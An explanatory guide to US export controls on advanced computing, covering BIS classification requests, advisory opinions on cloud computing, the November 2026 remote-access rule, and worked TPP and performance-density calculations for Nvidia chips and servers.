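The current split between self-classification and Commerce requests dates largely from June 2010. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) limited the 30-day classification request to a few categories of mass-market products and products exported under License Exception ENC. Companies could classify most others themselves once they had registered with BIS and agreed to report yearly. The rule also ended the need to send separate requests to BIS and the National Security Agency. BIS abolished the registration in 2016 but kept the yearly report, so the government now learns about many of these products only after companies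 have started exporting them.

Classification is also easier for resellers here than with other products. For items in (b)(1), an exporter may rely on the producer's own classification, and for items in any of the three paragraphs it may rely on a determination that BIS issued to the producer. According to BIS, the exporter must still file its own sales reports where the rules require them. A distributor of high-capacity routers, for example, can use the manufacturer's CCATS but must report its own sales. The distributor should also check what the determination covered. A finding about a server's encryption may not settle whether the server meets the advanced computing criteria and belongs in a .z paragraph once accelerators are installed.

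### The request for AI models

In January 2025, BIS created a classification request specifically for AI models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and introduced 4E091, the entry for AI model weights. 4E091 covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, except those trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) presents the entry as one of several for emerging technologies.

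Because of that exclusion, the computation threshold for controlling closed models could rise whenever somebody published a more capable model. A developer could ask BIS under section 748.3(f) to confirm that its model was below the threshold, or use technical notes in the entry to classify the model without asking BIS.

A developer might have wanted confirmation because the test required judgment. It compared models by their average on "widely used benchmarks", but paragraph (f) did not specify which benchmarks counted. A model could beat the best published model at mathematics and lose to it at coding, so the choice of benchmarks could decide the outcome. The developer then had to estimate the computation needed to train a model as capable as the published one, and competent engineers could disagree on that estimate.

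The question never became pressing, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, although paragraph (f) was still in the regulations in July 2026. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule, which removed 4E091, does not mention paragraph (f). But the rule amends the part of the EAR that contained the paragraph and rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS has probably deleted the paragraph too. Even if it remains, it has no practical effect, because its only purpose was to confirm that a model was outside 4E091, which no longer exists.

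### When it is worth asking

A classification request is most useful when a company knows the facts about its product but cannot tell how an entry applies to them. For example, whether the cluster of 21 EPYC servers falls under 4A003.b depends on whether its network counts as proprietary or industry-standard. A manufacturer that uses a new kind of network can describe it exactly and still be unsure which of the two it is. BIS can decide that question.

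BIS is less helpful when the applicant lacks the facts. It does not test the product, so an applicant that has the wrong clock frequency or has lost a part's development records will get an answer based on wrong or incomplete information. The company should take its measurements first. A request also adds little if the measurements are clear and far from every threshold, as with a single EPYC server. A written self-classification is then enough, unless an important customer insists on an official determination.

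A two-month wait is usually tolerable for a product that will sell for ten years, but much less so for a server that the manufacturer will replace within a year. The company may be able to keep selling while it waits, either by selling to customers for whom neither possible code would require a license or by treating the product as if the stricter code applied. Shipping under the less strict code while the request is pending is riskier, because the request is evidence that the company had doubts.

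Disclosure is a smaller problem for most companies, though it can matter for an unreleased chip. The Export Control Reform Act bars public release of classification requests unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. Officials in other departments may still see the technical papers, as they do on the special track and in encryption reviews.

The hardest case is a product that the company has exported for years as EAR99. If BIS assigns it an ECCN that requires a license for some of the destinations the company has shipped to, the company has to deal with both past and future shipments. If it keeps using EAR99 after that, it can no longer defend the classification as a reasonable reading of an unclear entry. Some companies may prefer not to ask for these reasons, but not asking avoids only the official answer. If neither the entry nor the product has changed,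 the ECCN already applied before BIS answered, and a company that doesn't ask may keep shipping without required licenses. A company that expects to sell a borderline product widely will usually do better to ask before the first shipment, when an unwelcome answer affects only its sales plans.

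## Advisory opinions and other official guidance

An exporter that knows the right ECCN for its product may still be unsure what the EAR require. For instance, a company with servers in Virginia may not know whether it exports anything when a customer abroad rents time on them. A classification determination cannot answer that question, but the company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion under section 748.3(c) of the EAR. In an advisory opinion, BIS can interpret any part of the regulations in writing or advise whether a particular transaction needs a license.

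The company sends its request by mail, by email or through the BIS website. For a question of interpretation, BIS asks for little more than contact details. For a question about a transaction, the company must also supply the model numbers, any ECCNs it knows, all available information on the parties and the end use, and enough technical material for BIS to verify the classification. The technical material matters because advice about a license can be wrong if it is based on the wrong ECCN.

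Section 750.2 gives BIS 30 calendar days to answer an advisory opinion request. BIS took longer to issue two of its best-known opinions, both on cloud computing. It issued the first in January 2009, 90 days after receiving the request and 60 days after the applicant answered a follow-up question. The second, issued in November 2014, took 49 days.

BIS can advise that it would probably grant a license, but the company still has to apply, and BIS can refuse. A company also may not cite an advisory opinion as evidence that its product is outside another agency's jurisdiction.

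### Which opinions BIS publishes

BIS publishes only the opinions it thinks may be of general interest. Its *Advisory Opinions* web page lists about 40 from 2003 to 2023, on subjects including bullet-proof windshield glass and artwork for Cuba. One from December 2013 applies the "specially designed" test to multipurpose chip dies. The latest dates from September 2023, and none of the three from that year concerns the advanced computing entries, so a chipmaker with a question about 3A090 has no published opinion on that entry to consult.

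Before publishing an advisory opinion, BIS removes identifying details that the Export Control Reform Act protects. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Deemed Exports Advisory Opinion* reproduces an opinion on foreign employees working temporarily in the United States. In it, the applicant is "Company A", its parent is "Company B" and the parent's home country is "Country X". BIS kept one detail about the country, which is that it belongs to Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners. Readers need that detail to judge whether the opinion fits their own case.

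A published opinion can also go out of date. In July 2009 BIS interpreted ECCN 1A007, the entry on detonation equipment, and that December it removed the note that the interpretation concerned. A 2020 copy of BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page marked the interpretation as superseded, and the current page no longer lists it.

### How much force each kind of guidance has

Companies get guidance from BIS in several forms, and only the first two in this table can create a license requirement.

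| Form | Whom it concerns | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Everyone | Binding until BIS amends it |
| "Is informed" letter | The company that receives it | Binding for the exports it specifies |
| Advisory opinion | Mainly the company that asked | BIS's written interpretation, applied to stated facts |
| FAQ, guidance or policy statement | All exporters | BIS's general interpretation, with no individual company's facts |
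| Telephone answer | The caller | None of its own |

Section 748.3 requires a written request for an advisory opinion, so a telephone answer does not count as one. A call can help a company find the right section, but it leaves no agreed record of what the caller asked or which facts the official heard.

FAQs and policy statements reach more people than an advisory opinion and often appear sooner, but BIS can revise them just as quickly. They can also leave companies unsure which rules still apply. The AI Diffusion Rule had written some earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. Morrison Foerster reports that the status of this guidance became unclear after BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

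One such uncertainty, over licenses for the most powerful AI chips, lasted a year. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send these chips to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, even if the receiving office was elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another section, and after the May 2025 announcement companies asked whether it still applied. BIS (2026) answered in guidance of May 31, 2026, that it did. In BIS's view the guidance created no new duty, so a company that had stopped applying for these licenses had been required to have them all along.

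### The "is informed" letter

An "is informed" letter notifies a company that specified exports need a license, even if the CCL does not require one. BIS can send one under several sections of Part 744 of the EAR, which contains most of the rules on end users and end uses. These sections restrict exports for purposes such as missiles, military use in certain countries and some supercomputers. They allow BIS to require a license where it finds an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item for the restricted purpose or divert it to that purpose.

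Only a senior BIS official can give the notice or direct someone else to give it. The official can give it orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. Unlike an ordinary telephone answer from BIS, an oral notice binds the company at once.

Suppose the server with two EPYC 9654 processors belongs in the lightly controlled 4A994. The manufacturer can normally sell it to an ordinary commercial customer in China without a license. If BIS then sends the manufacturer a letter requiring a license for exports of this model to China, the server remains in 4A994, but the manufacturer must apply for a license before the next shipment. A BIS determination confirming the 4A994 classification would not remove this requirement, because the classification is not in dispute. BIS can impose the same requirement on an EAR99 item.

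The letter binds only its recipient. A competitor with an almost identical server can keep selling it until the competitor gets its own letter or BIS changes the regulations, as BIS did in October 2022, some weeks after writing to Nvidia and AMD. But even without a letter, a company needs a license if it knows that its customer will use the server for a purpose that Part 744 restricts.

The letter's main advantage for BIS is speed, since it can stop a shipment without drafting a rule for a whole industry. The disadvantage is for companies that cannot see the letter. A reseller will not find its requirements in the CCL, the Country Chart or the Entity List, so a careful reseller asks the manufacturer whether BIS has imposed any special requirement on the product.

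### The 2009 opinion on cloud computing

The most influential of the published opinions concerns companies that rent out computing power over the internet. In October 2008, a company whose name BIS withheld asked five questions about such services. BIS (2009) answered on January 13, 2009, that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", and cloud companies came to rely on that sentence.

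BIS reasoned that the EAR govern the movement of items and that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer sends data to be processed on a computer that does not move. However, if the provider sends the customer special software needed to connect, that is an export unless the software is publicly available. Unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting that teach the customer to use the service are also technology subject to the EAR.

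The second question concerned section 744.6, which restricts what US persons may do to support weapons programs. BIS decided that this section can apply to a service even when the service is outside the EAR. A provider therefore needed a license if it knew that its computing power would directly assist certain missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability", so a provider could not protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

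BIS then considered who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. It found that the provider is normally not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. This relieved providers of a duty to screen every download. But BIS also found that the customer "cannot be the exporter", because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. BIS did not say who the exporter is in that case, which left it unclear who should apply for a license.

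The fourth answer is the most relevant to later AI data centers. It concerned License Exception APP, which covered certain computers and barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS held that an exported computer remains under such restrictions when its owner uses it for a computing service, although the service itself is outside the EAR. BIS made an exception only for clouds where a customer might be using several systems at once and nobody could tell which ones. A provider that reserves an identifiable group of servers for one customer, as AI companies often want, does not fit that description.

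Finally, BIS told the company that it did not have to ask about customers' nationality. It warned that Treasury Department sanctions might still require a license for some places and people, and that "any deviation from the factual circumstances" could change the company's obligations. The company had said that customers run pre-determined programs, that the connection software is usually open source, and that the provider cannot see which application a customer runs. A provider whose engineers help a customer train a model differs on at least the last of these facts.

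### How cloud companies came to rely on it

BIS built on the opinion twice. In January 2011 it considered foreign nationals who maintain a cloud provider's servers and may see customers' controlled files. Such access can count as a "deemed export" to their home country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that BIS concluded the provider needs no license for this because it is not the exporter of the customers' technology. The provider's own controlled software and technology remained subject to the ordinary rules.

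The 2014 request came from a company that wanted customers to run applications on its servers instead of downloading them. It asked whether foreign government users could run certain encryption software this way, given that exporting the software to them would require a license. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) cited the agency's 2009 answer and found "no basis for a license requirement", since nobody exports the software. The same program could therefore require a license if customers downloaded it but not if they ran it on the company's servers. BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context". The opinion concerned servers in the United States.

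DeButts (2014), an export lawyer, told clients that the three opinions gave cloud companies "an effective safe harbor", provided they still screened their business partners and made no unlicensed exports of their own. The opinions were influential partly because there was little other guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing and that BIS was the only one of the main export agencies with formal guidance on it. Nixon Peabody (2011) was more cautious, warning that the first two opinions covered a limited range of situations and left customers responsible for compliance.

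The opinions mattered more in practice after October 2022. A Chinese company that could not buy an AI chip without a license could rent time on one abroad, and the chip's owner could cite BIS's view that renting out computing power was not an export.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS first dealt with remote access to AI chips through conditions on licenses. Under a January 2026 rule, certain applicants had to show that the buyer would screen its customers for unauthorized remote access. The applicants also had to list remote users located in China and seven other places, or owned by companies headquartered there. These requirements applied only when the exporter needed a license.

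In the November 2026 rule, the license requirement for data centers depends on remote access itself. It applies above 12 million TPP of computing power for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The new section 744.24 covers chips in 3A090.a and .b, related servers, and later transfers of either within the foreign country. In its press release, BIS (2026) says this aligns remote access with the controls on physical shipment.

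The threshold is hard to avoid. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together data centers that are networked to work as a unified whole. If two sites each rent 1,300 chips with a TPP of 5,000 to the same Chinese company, each provides 6.5 million TPP, which is below the limit, but if the sites are linked they count as 13 million, which is above it. The license requirement also applies if an operator bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese one. BIS then expects the owner or operator of the data center, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get the license.

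BIS did this by attaching the requirement to the chips and how their owner will use them, without declaring that a computing service is an export. Similarly, in the 2009 opinion, the restrictions of License Exception APP still applied to a computer when it was used for cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. The opinions still appear to protect a provider that rents out less than the threshold, uses chips outside the covered entries, or serves only customers with no parent company in the listed places. They probably also protect a provider whose data center is in the United States, because its chips never leave the country.

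### The dispute over earlier data centers

Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". In explaining the rule, BIS also made assertions about whether those earlier arrangements were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable".

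BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau. "For" is wider than "to", and on a broad reading it could cover chips that a Malaysian company buys and installs at a Chinese company's request, even if the Chinese company never owns them.

Wiley reads the earlier law differently. It says that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would require a license. It cites the 2009 opinion and BIS's 2014 reaffirmation of it. BIS's wording also gives this reading some support, since an extension of a control presumably covers something that the old control did not.

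Whether the exporter needed a license depends largely on who received the chips. If the data center in Malaysia belonged to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the exporter had needed a license since November 2023, and the cloud opinions are no defense because they did not cover shipping hardware to such a buyer. If an independent Malaysian operator bought the chips and rented them to many customers, including some Chinese ones, Wiley's reading seems better because the chips went to a Malaysian company and BIS had said for 17 years that the rental itself was not subject to the EAR. The hardest case is an independent operator that bought its chips to fill a single Chinese customer's order and reserved all of them for that customer. BIS could argue that the customer was the real end user, and the operator could answer that the 2009 opinion set no limit on how much one customer may rent.

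BIS's guidance of May 2026 allowed data centers that might have received chips without a required license to keep using and servicing them "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS limited this relief to "bona fide operators" without defining the term. The firm thinks the relief covers General Prohibition 10, the ban on dealing in items known to have been exported illegally. The guidance also pointed companies to BIS's procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reads as a possible sign that BIS will look into past transactions.

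An operator can apply for the new license without conceding that it needed one before, but in applying it will disclose to BIS whom it has been serving. The sanction BIS attached to the 90-day deadline affects only future exports. To penalize an earlier shipment, the government would still have to show that the shipment broke the rules in force at the time.

### What an opinion protects against

A company that follows a favorable opinion has strong evidence of good faith if BIS later objects. BIS would find it hard to argue that the company knowingly broke a rule that the agency had said in writing did not apply. But the opinion is not a license and does not guarantee immunity. The company has to show that it did what it described in its request, and if the request left out an unfavorable fact, the opinion may not cover what the company did.

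An advisory opinion also does not prevent the law from changing. The company that asked in 2008 must comply with the November 2026 rule even if its service has not changed. It may get little warning from the office that advised it, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, according to the press release.

Companies that did not request an opinion have a weaker claim because, according to Morgan Lewis (2012), BIS's guidance in an opinion applies only to the facts discussed there. Still, BIS published the 2009 opinion and used it to answer a different question in 2014. A cloud company with the same kind of service could reasonably treat the two letters as BIS's settled view and argue that it had no fair notice of any other. The argument weakens with each difference in the facts. A company that wants to rely on a published opinion can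 compare its service with the one described there and request its own opinion if a difference seems important.

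## Testing chips and servers against the advanced computing entries

To decide whether a chip falls under 3A090, a company calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density from its specifications and compares them with the thresholds in the entry. For some chips, it also has to decide whether the chip is meant for data centers. A server maker then uses the chip's classification to classify the server.

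The formulas and thresholds below come from the text of 3A090 that BIS printed in February 2025. BIS changed a date in a note about foundries in April 2026 and announced no threshold changes in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

### Total processing performance

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist mostly of such operations. The formula contains a 2 because datasheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore usually multiply a datasheet's TOPS or FLOPS figure (trillions of operations per second, on integers or floating-point numbers) by the bit length, without doubling it again.

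The bit length is the length of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits, the bit length is 16. Most AI chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the exporter calculates the TPP at each bit length and uses the highest result. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

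BIS assumes the peak rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims in its product literature. A company can't use a lower rate, even if real programs run more slowly. If the chip has several processing units, the company adds their TPPs.

The type of chip makes little difference to whether 3A090 applies. BIS lists graphics processors, tensor processors, vision processors, programmable logic and custom chips among those the entry can cover.

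### Performance density

A company calculates performance density by dividing the TPP by the "applicable die area", which includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors (the raised or stacked designs that chipmakers use in advanced processes). Memory dies don't count, so the high-bandwidth memory stacked beside an AI processor does not lower its density.

The whole area of a logic die counts, including the cache and any circuits the manufacturer has disabled. Disabling half the cores of a chip therefore halves its density as well as its TPP. A designer can also lower the density by spreading the same performance over a larger area of non-planar silicon, but adding a cheap die from an older planar process does not change it. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has no applicable die area, so its density cannot be calculated. The threshold that clearly still applies to it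 is a.1, which does not depend on density.

### The thresholds

A chip falls under one of the two paragraphs if it meets both conditions in any row, unless the data center criterion, discussed below, excludes it.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
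| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both paragraphs. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is outside if its density is below 3.2. At 2,400 or above, the density has to be below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters of logic die. Current lithography machines print dies of at most about 858 square millimeters, so a chip with a single advanced die cannot meet this condition.

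Paragraph b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 fits both a.1 and b.2. The exporter should treat it as 3A090.a, because the stricter requirements of that paragraph apply even though the chip also fits b.2.

Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its package or stack. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and occupies 120 square millimeters has a value of 6.7, so .c covers it. Paragraph .c no longer applies once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, provided that the package's main function is processing.

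### Four Nvidia chips

The A100 and the H100 are data center accelerators from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The H20 is a slower accelerator that Nvidia made for China, and the RTX 4090 is a gaming card. The rates and die areas for the A100, H100 and RTX 4090 are Nvidia's published figures. The H20 figures are commonly reported ones, based on the assumption that it uses the same die as the H100.

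For the A100, the calculation is:

- At 8 bits: 624 × 8 = 4,992
- At 16 bits: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- At 64 bits: 19.5 × 64 = 1,248
- Highest value, and so the TPP: 4,992
- Performance density: 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

The A100 narrowly meets both a.1 and a.2, with its TPP 4 percent above the threshold and its density 2 percent above. Like the A100, the other three chips reach their highest TPP at 8 bits.

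| Chip | Rate at 8 bits (trillions per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | None |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.68 | 3A090.a |

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below the threshold in b.1. At 300 trillion operations per second instead of 296, its TPP would be exactly 2,400 and it would fall under 3A090.b. A clock frequency about 1.4 percent higher would close the gap. The H20 already meets the TPP requirement in b.2 and is excluded only because its density is below 3.2. With the same performance on a die of 740 square millimeters or less, it would fall under b.2.

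Because the margin is so small, the rule on adding up processing units also matters. The figure of 2,368 includes only the H20's tensor cores, which do matrix arithmetic. The chip also has general-purpose cores, which reportedly perform 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 1,408. If these counted as separate processing units, the total would be 3,776 and the H20 would be in 3A090.b. Entry 3A090 does not define a processing unit. Nvidia could argue that the two kinds of core share schedulers and registers, so they cannot both reach their peak at once. The usual calculation leaves out the general-purpose cores, but a company with a new chip this close to a threshold has good reason to file a classification request.

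### Datasheets and sparsity

Many datasheets list rates that assume sparsity. Nvidia's tensor cores, for example, can skip some multiplications if two of every four values in a matrix are zero, which doubles the theoretical rate. If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, BIS counts only the rate for dense ones, where the chip skips nothing. This rule overrides the assumption that the highest advertised rate is the correct one.

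The H100 datasheet lists 3,958 teraflops at 8 bits, with a footnote indicating that the figure assumes sparsity. Multiplying it by 8 gives 31,664, twice the correct TPP. The RTX 4090's advertised 1,321 "AI TOPS" similarly gives a TPP of about 10,570 instead of 5,285. Neither error changes which paragraph of the entry applies, because both chips' correct TPPs are above 4,800. But a data center chip with a true TPP of 1,400 would appear to have 2,800, and its maker might apply for licenses it does not need.

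The opposite error, halving a rate that is already dense, is more dangerous. In the A100's specifications the number 624 appears twice, as the dense rate at 8 bits and as the sparse rate at 16 bits. An engineer who knows that Nvidia advertises sparse rates might halve the 8-bit rate by mistake and calculate 312 × 8 = 2,496. The density would then be 3.02, and the A100 would appear to belong in 3A090.b. An exporter should therefore read the footnote for each row of a datasheet and check the result at a second bit length. For the A100, the 8-bit and 16-bit results should match.

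### Why BIS replaced the 2022 test

BIS introduced 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The original test covered a chip if its bit length times its trillions of operations per second was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting transfers to or from ordinary working memory.

The A100 met both conditions. Its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold. Nvidia then sold the A800 in China, which had the same computing speed but fell outside the entry because its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The RTX 4090 also fell outside the entry, because it has only the ordinary connection to its host computer, which runs at about 64 gigabytes per second.

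Companies commenting on the rule also objected to the speed measure because BIS had not defined an "operation" and the industry had no consistent definition. One commenter noted that a programmable chip has no inherent speed until somebody programs it. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practitioner's guide, like the one for Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), but decided to rewrite the entry instead.

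The new test took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS kept the number 4,800, defined the operation as a multiply-accumulate and added performance density. BIS also dropped the condition on links, as the National Law Review reported. In one reply to commenters, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer rate in 3A090, but the revised entry contains no such condition, and an exporter should follow the entry.

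Without the condition on links, slowing a chip's connections no longer takes it out of 3A090, so the A800 has the same classification as the A100. The density thresholds address another way around the rule, combining many small, efficient chips that are each below 4,800. But the change also removed a feature that had separated data center accelerators from gaming cards. The RTX 4090 came under 3A090.a although Nvidia had not changed it. BIS now separates the two kinds of product partly by the market a chip is meant for.

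### "Designed or marketed" for data centers

A chip can meet a threshold in the table and still be outside 3A090. Under Note 2 to the entry, paragraphs .a and .b do not apply to a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A processor for self-driving cars with a TPP of 3,000, for example, is outside the entry if its maker neither designed it for data centers nor markets it for them.

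A chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more is in 3A090.a regardless of its market. Its market affects only whether the exporter can use two license exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

| Chip | For data centers | Not for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 3A090.a, without NAC or ACA | 3A090.a, with NAC or ACA possible |
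| TPP below 4,800, thresholds of a.2 met | 3A090.a, without NAC or ACA | Outside 3A090 |
| TPP below 4,800, thresholds of .b met | 3A090.b, with NAC or ACA possible | Outside 3A090 |

NAC requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notification and can refuse it. BIS's correction *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) separated out ACA for transactions that need no notification. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800, so a seller that wants to send it to China can try NAC before applying for a license.

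A chip's classification can depend heavily on its market, as two other Nvidia products show. The L4, a small data center card, and the RTX 4070, a gaming card, use the same type of 294.5-square-millimeter die. From Nvidia's figures, the L4 has a TPP of 1,940 and a density of 6.59, and the RTX 4070 has a TPP of 1,864 and a density of 6.33. Both meet the thresholds of a.2. But the L4 falls under 3A090.a because Nvidia sells it for data centers, while the RTX 4070 is outside 3A090 altogether and probably belongs in an entry with only anti-terrorism controls.

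Entry 3A090 does not define "designed or marketed" or list the evidence that counts. Physical features are good evidence of what a product was designed for. A card without fans depends on a server's airflow, and a module that fits only a server board has no use in a desktop. Fast links to other accelerators also suggest a data center, while display outputs and a desktop cooler suggest a workstation or gaming machine.

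To determine how a chip is marketed, an exporter can look at where the manufacturer's website lists it, the brochures and license terms, and which customers the sales staff approach. For instance, Nvidia's license for its gaming drivers has for years barred most data center use. This supports the view that Nvidia does not market its gaming cards for data centers, though it would be weak evidence if salespeople were offering the cards to cloud companies.

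The word "or" means that either design or marketing is enough. A company cannot rely on a chip's origin as a gaming product if it now advertises the chip for server racks. If some buyers install gaming cards in data centers without the maker's encouragement, that alone does not show that the maker designed or marketed the cards for that use. However, an exporter that knows of such a use has to check the end-use rules.

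Workstation cards are hard to classify because they often share a die with data center cards and do some of the same work. Suppose a card has a TPP of 4,200 and a die of 609 square millimeters, giving it a performance density of 6.9. If its maker sells it only for engineers' desktops, the chip is outside 3A090. If the brochure also recommends it for "rack servers and virtual workstations", the maker is marketing it at least partly for data centers, and the chip is probably in 3A090.a. No classification falls between these two, so the brochure's wording could decide whether a sale to China needs a license.

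3A090 does not specify whether the manufacturer's or a reseller's marketing counts. The most natural reading is that the manufacturer's does, since otherwise one shop's advertisement could change the classification of a product sold worldwide. But a reseller that advertises the card for data centers would have trouble arguing, for its own exports, that nobody markets it for that use. Manufacturers and resellers should both keep dated copies of their marketing material with the classification record, since websites change and BIS may ask about a shipment years later.

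The same evidence matters less for a workstation card with a TPP of 5,800. The chip is in 3A090.a either way, so the company only has to decide whether it can use NAC or ACA.

### From the chip to the computer

ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain these chips, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Paragraph .a applies if the product contains a chip that meets the limits of 3A090.a, and paragraph .b applies if it contains one that meets the limits of 3A090.b. An H100 chip on its own is in 3A090.a, so a card that carries it can be in 4A090.a.

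BIS explained in 2023 that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, whereas APP describes the combined performance of several. A server maker therefore does not add the chips' TPPs together. Eight H20s have a total TPP of 18,944, almost four times the threshold in a.1, but a server containing them is outside 4A090 because no single H20 meets the limits.

A computer with even one 3A090 chip falls under 4A090. A commenter objected that this was too broad for civilian products with a single such chip and asked BIS to exempt them unless the maker was evading the rules. BIS refused, replying that the chip changes the technical characteristics of the whole computer and that, without 4A090, companies could avoid the controls by building chips into larger products.

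One of the two main limits on 4A090 is that the product must be a general-purpose computer or a part for one. BIS does not classify DNA sequencing machines, network security appliances, routers or switches in Category 4. It advises exporters to classify such a system first as if it had no 3A090 chip and no encryption. If the result is an entry in Category 4, 4A090 probably applies.

Under BIS's Note 4, chips that Note 2 excludes from 3A090 do not bring a computer into 4A090, so a server with eight RTX 4070 cards is outside the entry. If the server's maker advertises it for data centers, however, BIS could argue that the maker is now marketing the chips for data centers too, and the notes do not settle whether that is correct.

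### When a .z paragraph applies

Many servers fit another entry as well as 4A090 because they encrypt data or exceed the APP threshold in 4A003.b. Under the 2022 rule, such a product kept its usual ECCN but needed a license if it met the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090. A product in 5A002, an encryption entry, could therefore need a license for a reason not listed in that entry. Companies complained that their compliance systems could not handle what amounted to two classifications for one product.

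In October 2023, BIS added a .z paragraph to nine ECCNs:

- 3A001, for certain electronic components
- 4A003, 4A004 and 4A005, for certain computers
- 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992, for encryption and related hardware
- 5D002 and 5D992, for the corresponding software

A product belongs in a .z paragraph if it fits another paragraph of the same entry and meets the limits of 3A090 or 4A090. For example, 5A002.z.1 covers products that fit 5A002.a and meet those limits. A product that meets the limits but fits none of the nine entries with .z paragraphs stays in 3A090 or 4A090.

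Exporters and customs officials can see from the letter z that the advanced computing controls apply. The original entry's controls also still apply. A company that usually ships its encryption products under License Exception ENC has to check whether it still can, because BIS excluded 5A002.z products from that exception for destinations under the advanced computing controls.

### An eight-accelerator server

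The earlier server with two AMD EPYC 9654 processors is now in a chassis with room for eight accelerators. Each processor performs about 5.68 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, for a TPP of 364, and even four times that would be below 1,600. Without accelerators, the server stays in 4A994 unless an encryption entry describes it. The empty slots don't change this, because 4A090 covers computers that contain the advanced computing chips, and this server has none of them.

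The manufacturer then installs eight H100s. Each has a TPP of 15,832 and Nvidia sells it for data centers, so each meets the limits of 3A090.a, and the server now meets those of 4A090.a. But the accelerators also raise the APP:

- 64-bit rate of one H100: 67 teraflops
- Weighted rate of one H100: 67 × 0.3 = 20.1 weighted teraflops (WT)
- Eight H100s: 160.8 WT
- With the two processors (3.41 WT): 164.2 WT

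The server is now above the 70 WT threshold in 4A003.b. Its total would still be 85 WT if calculated with the H100's lower 64-bit rate of 34 teraflops, which excludes the tensor cores. If 5A002 or 5A992 describes the server because of its encryption, the exporter uses the .z paragraph of that entry. Otherwise, the server belongs in 4A003.z. The advanced computing controls apply either way.

With eight H20s instead, the server has the same classification as when empty. No chip meets the limits of 3A090, and each performs only about 1 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, so the APP is about 5.8 WT.

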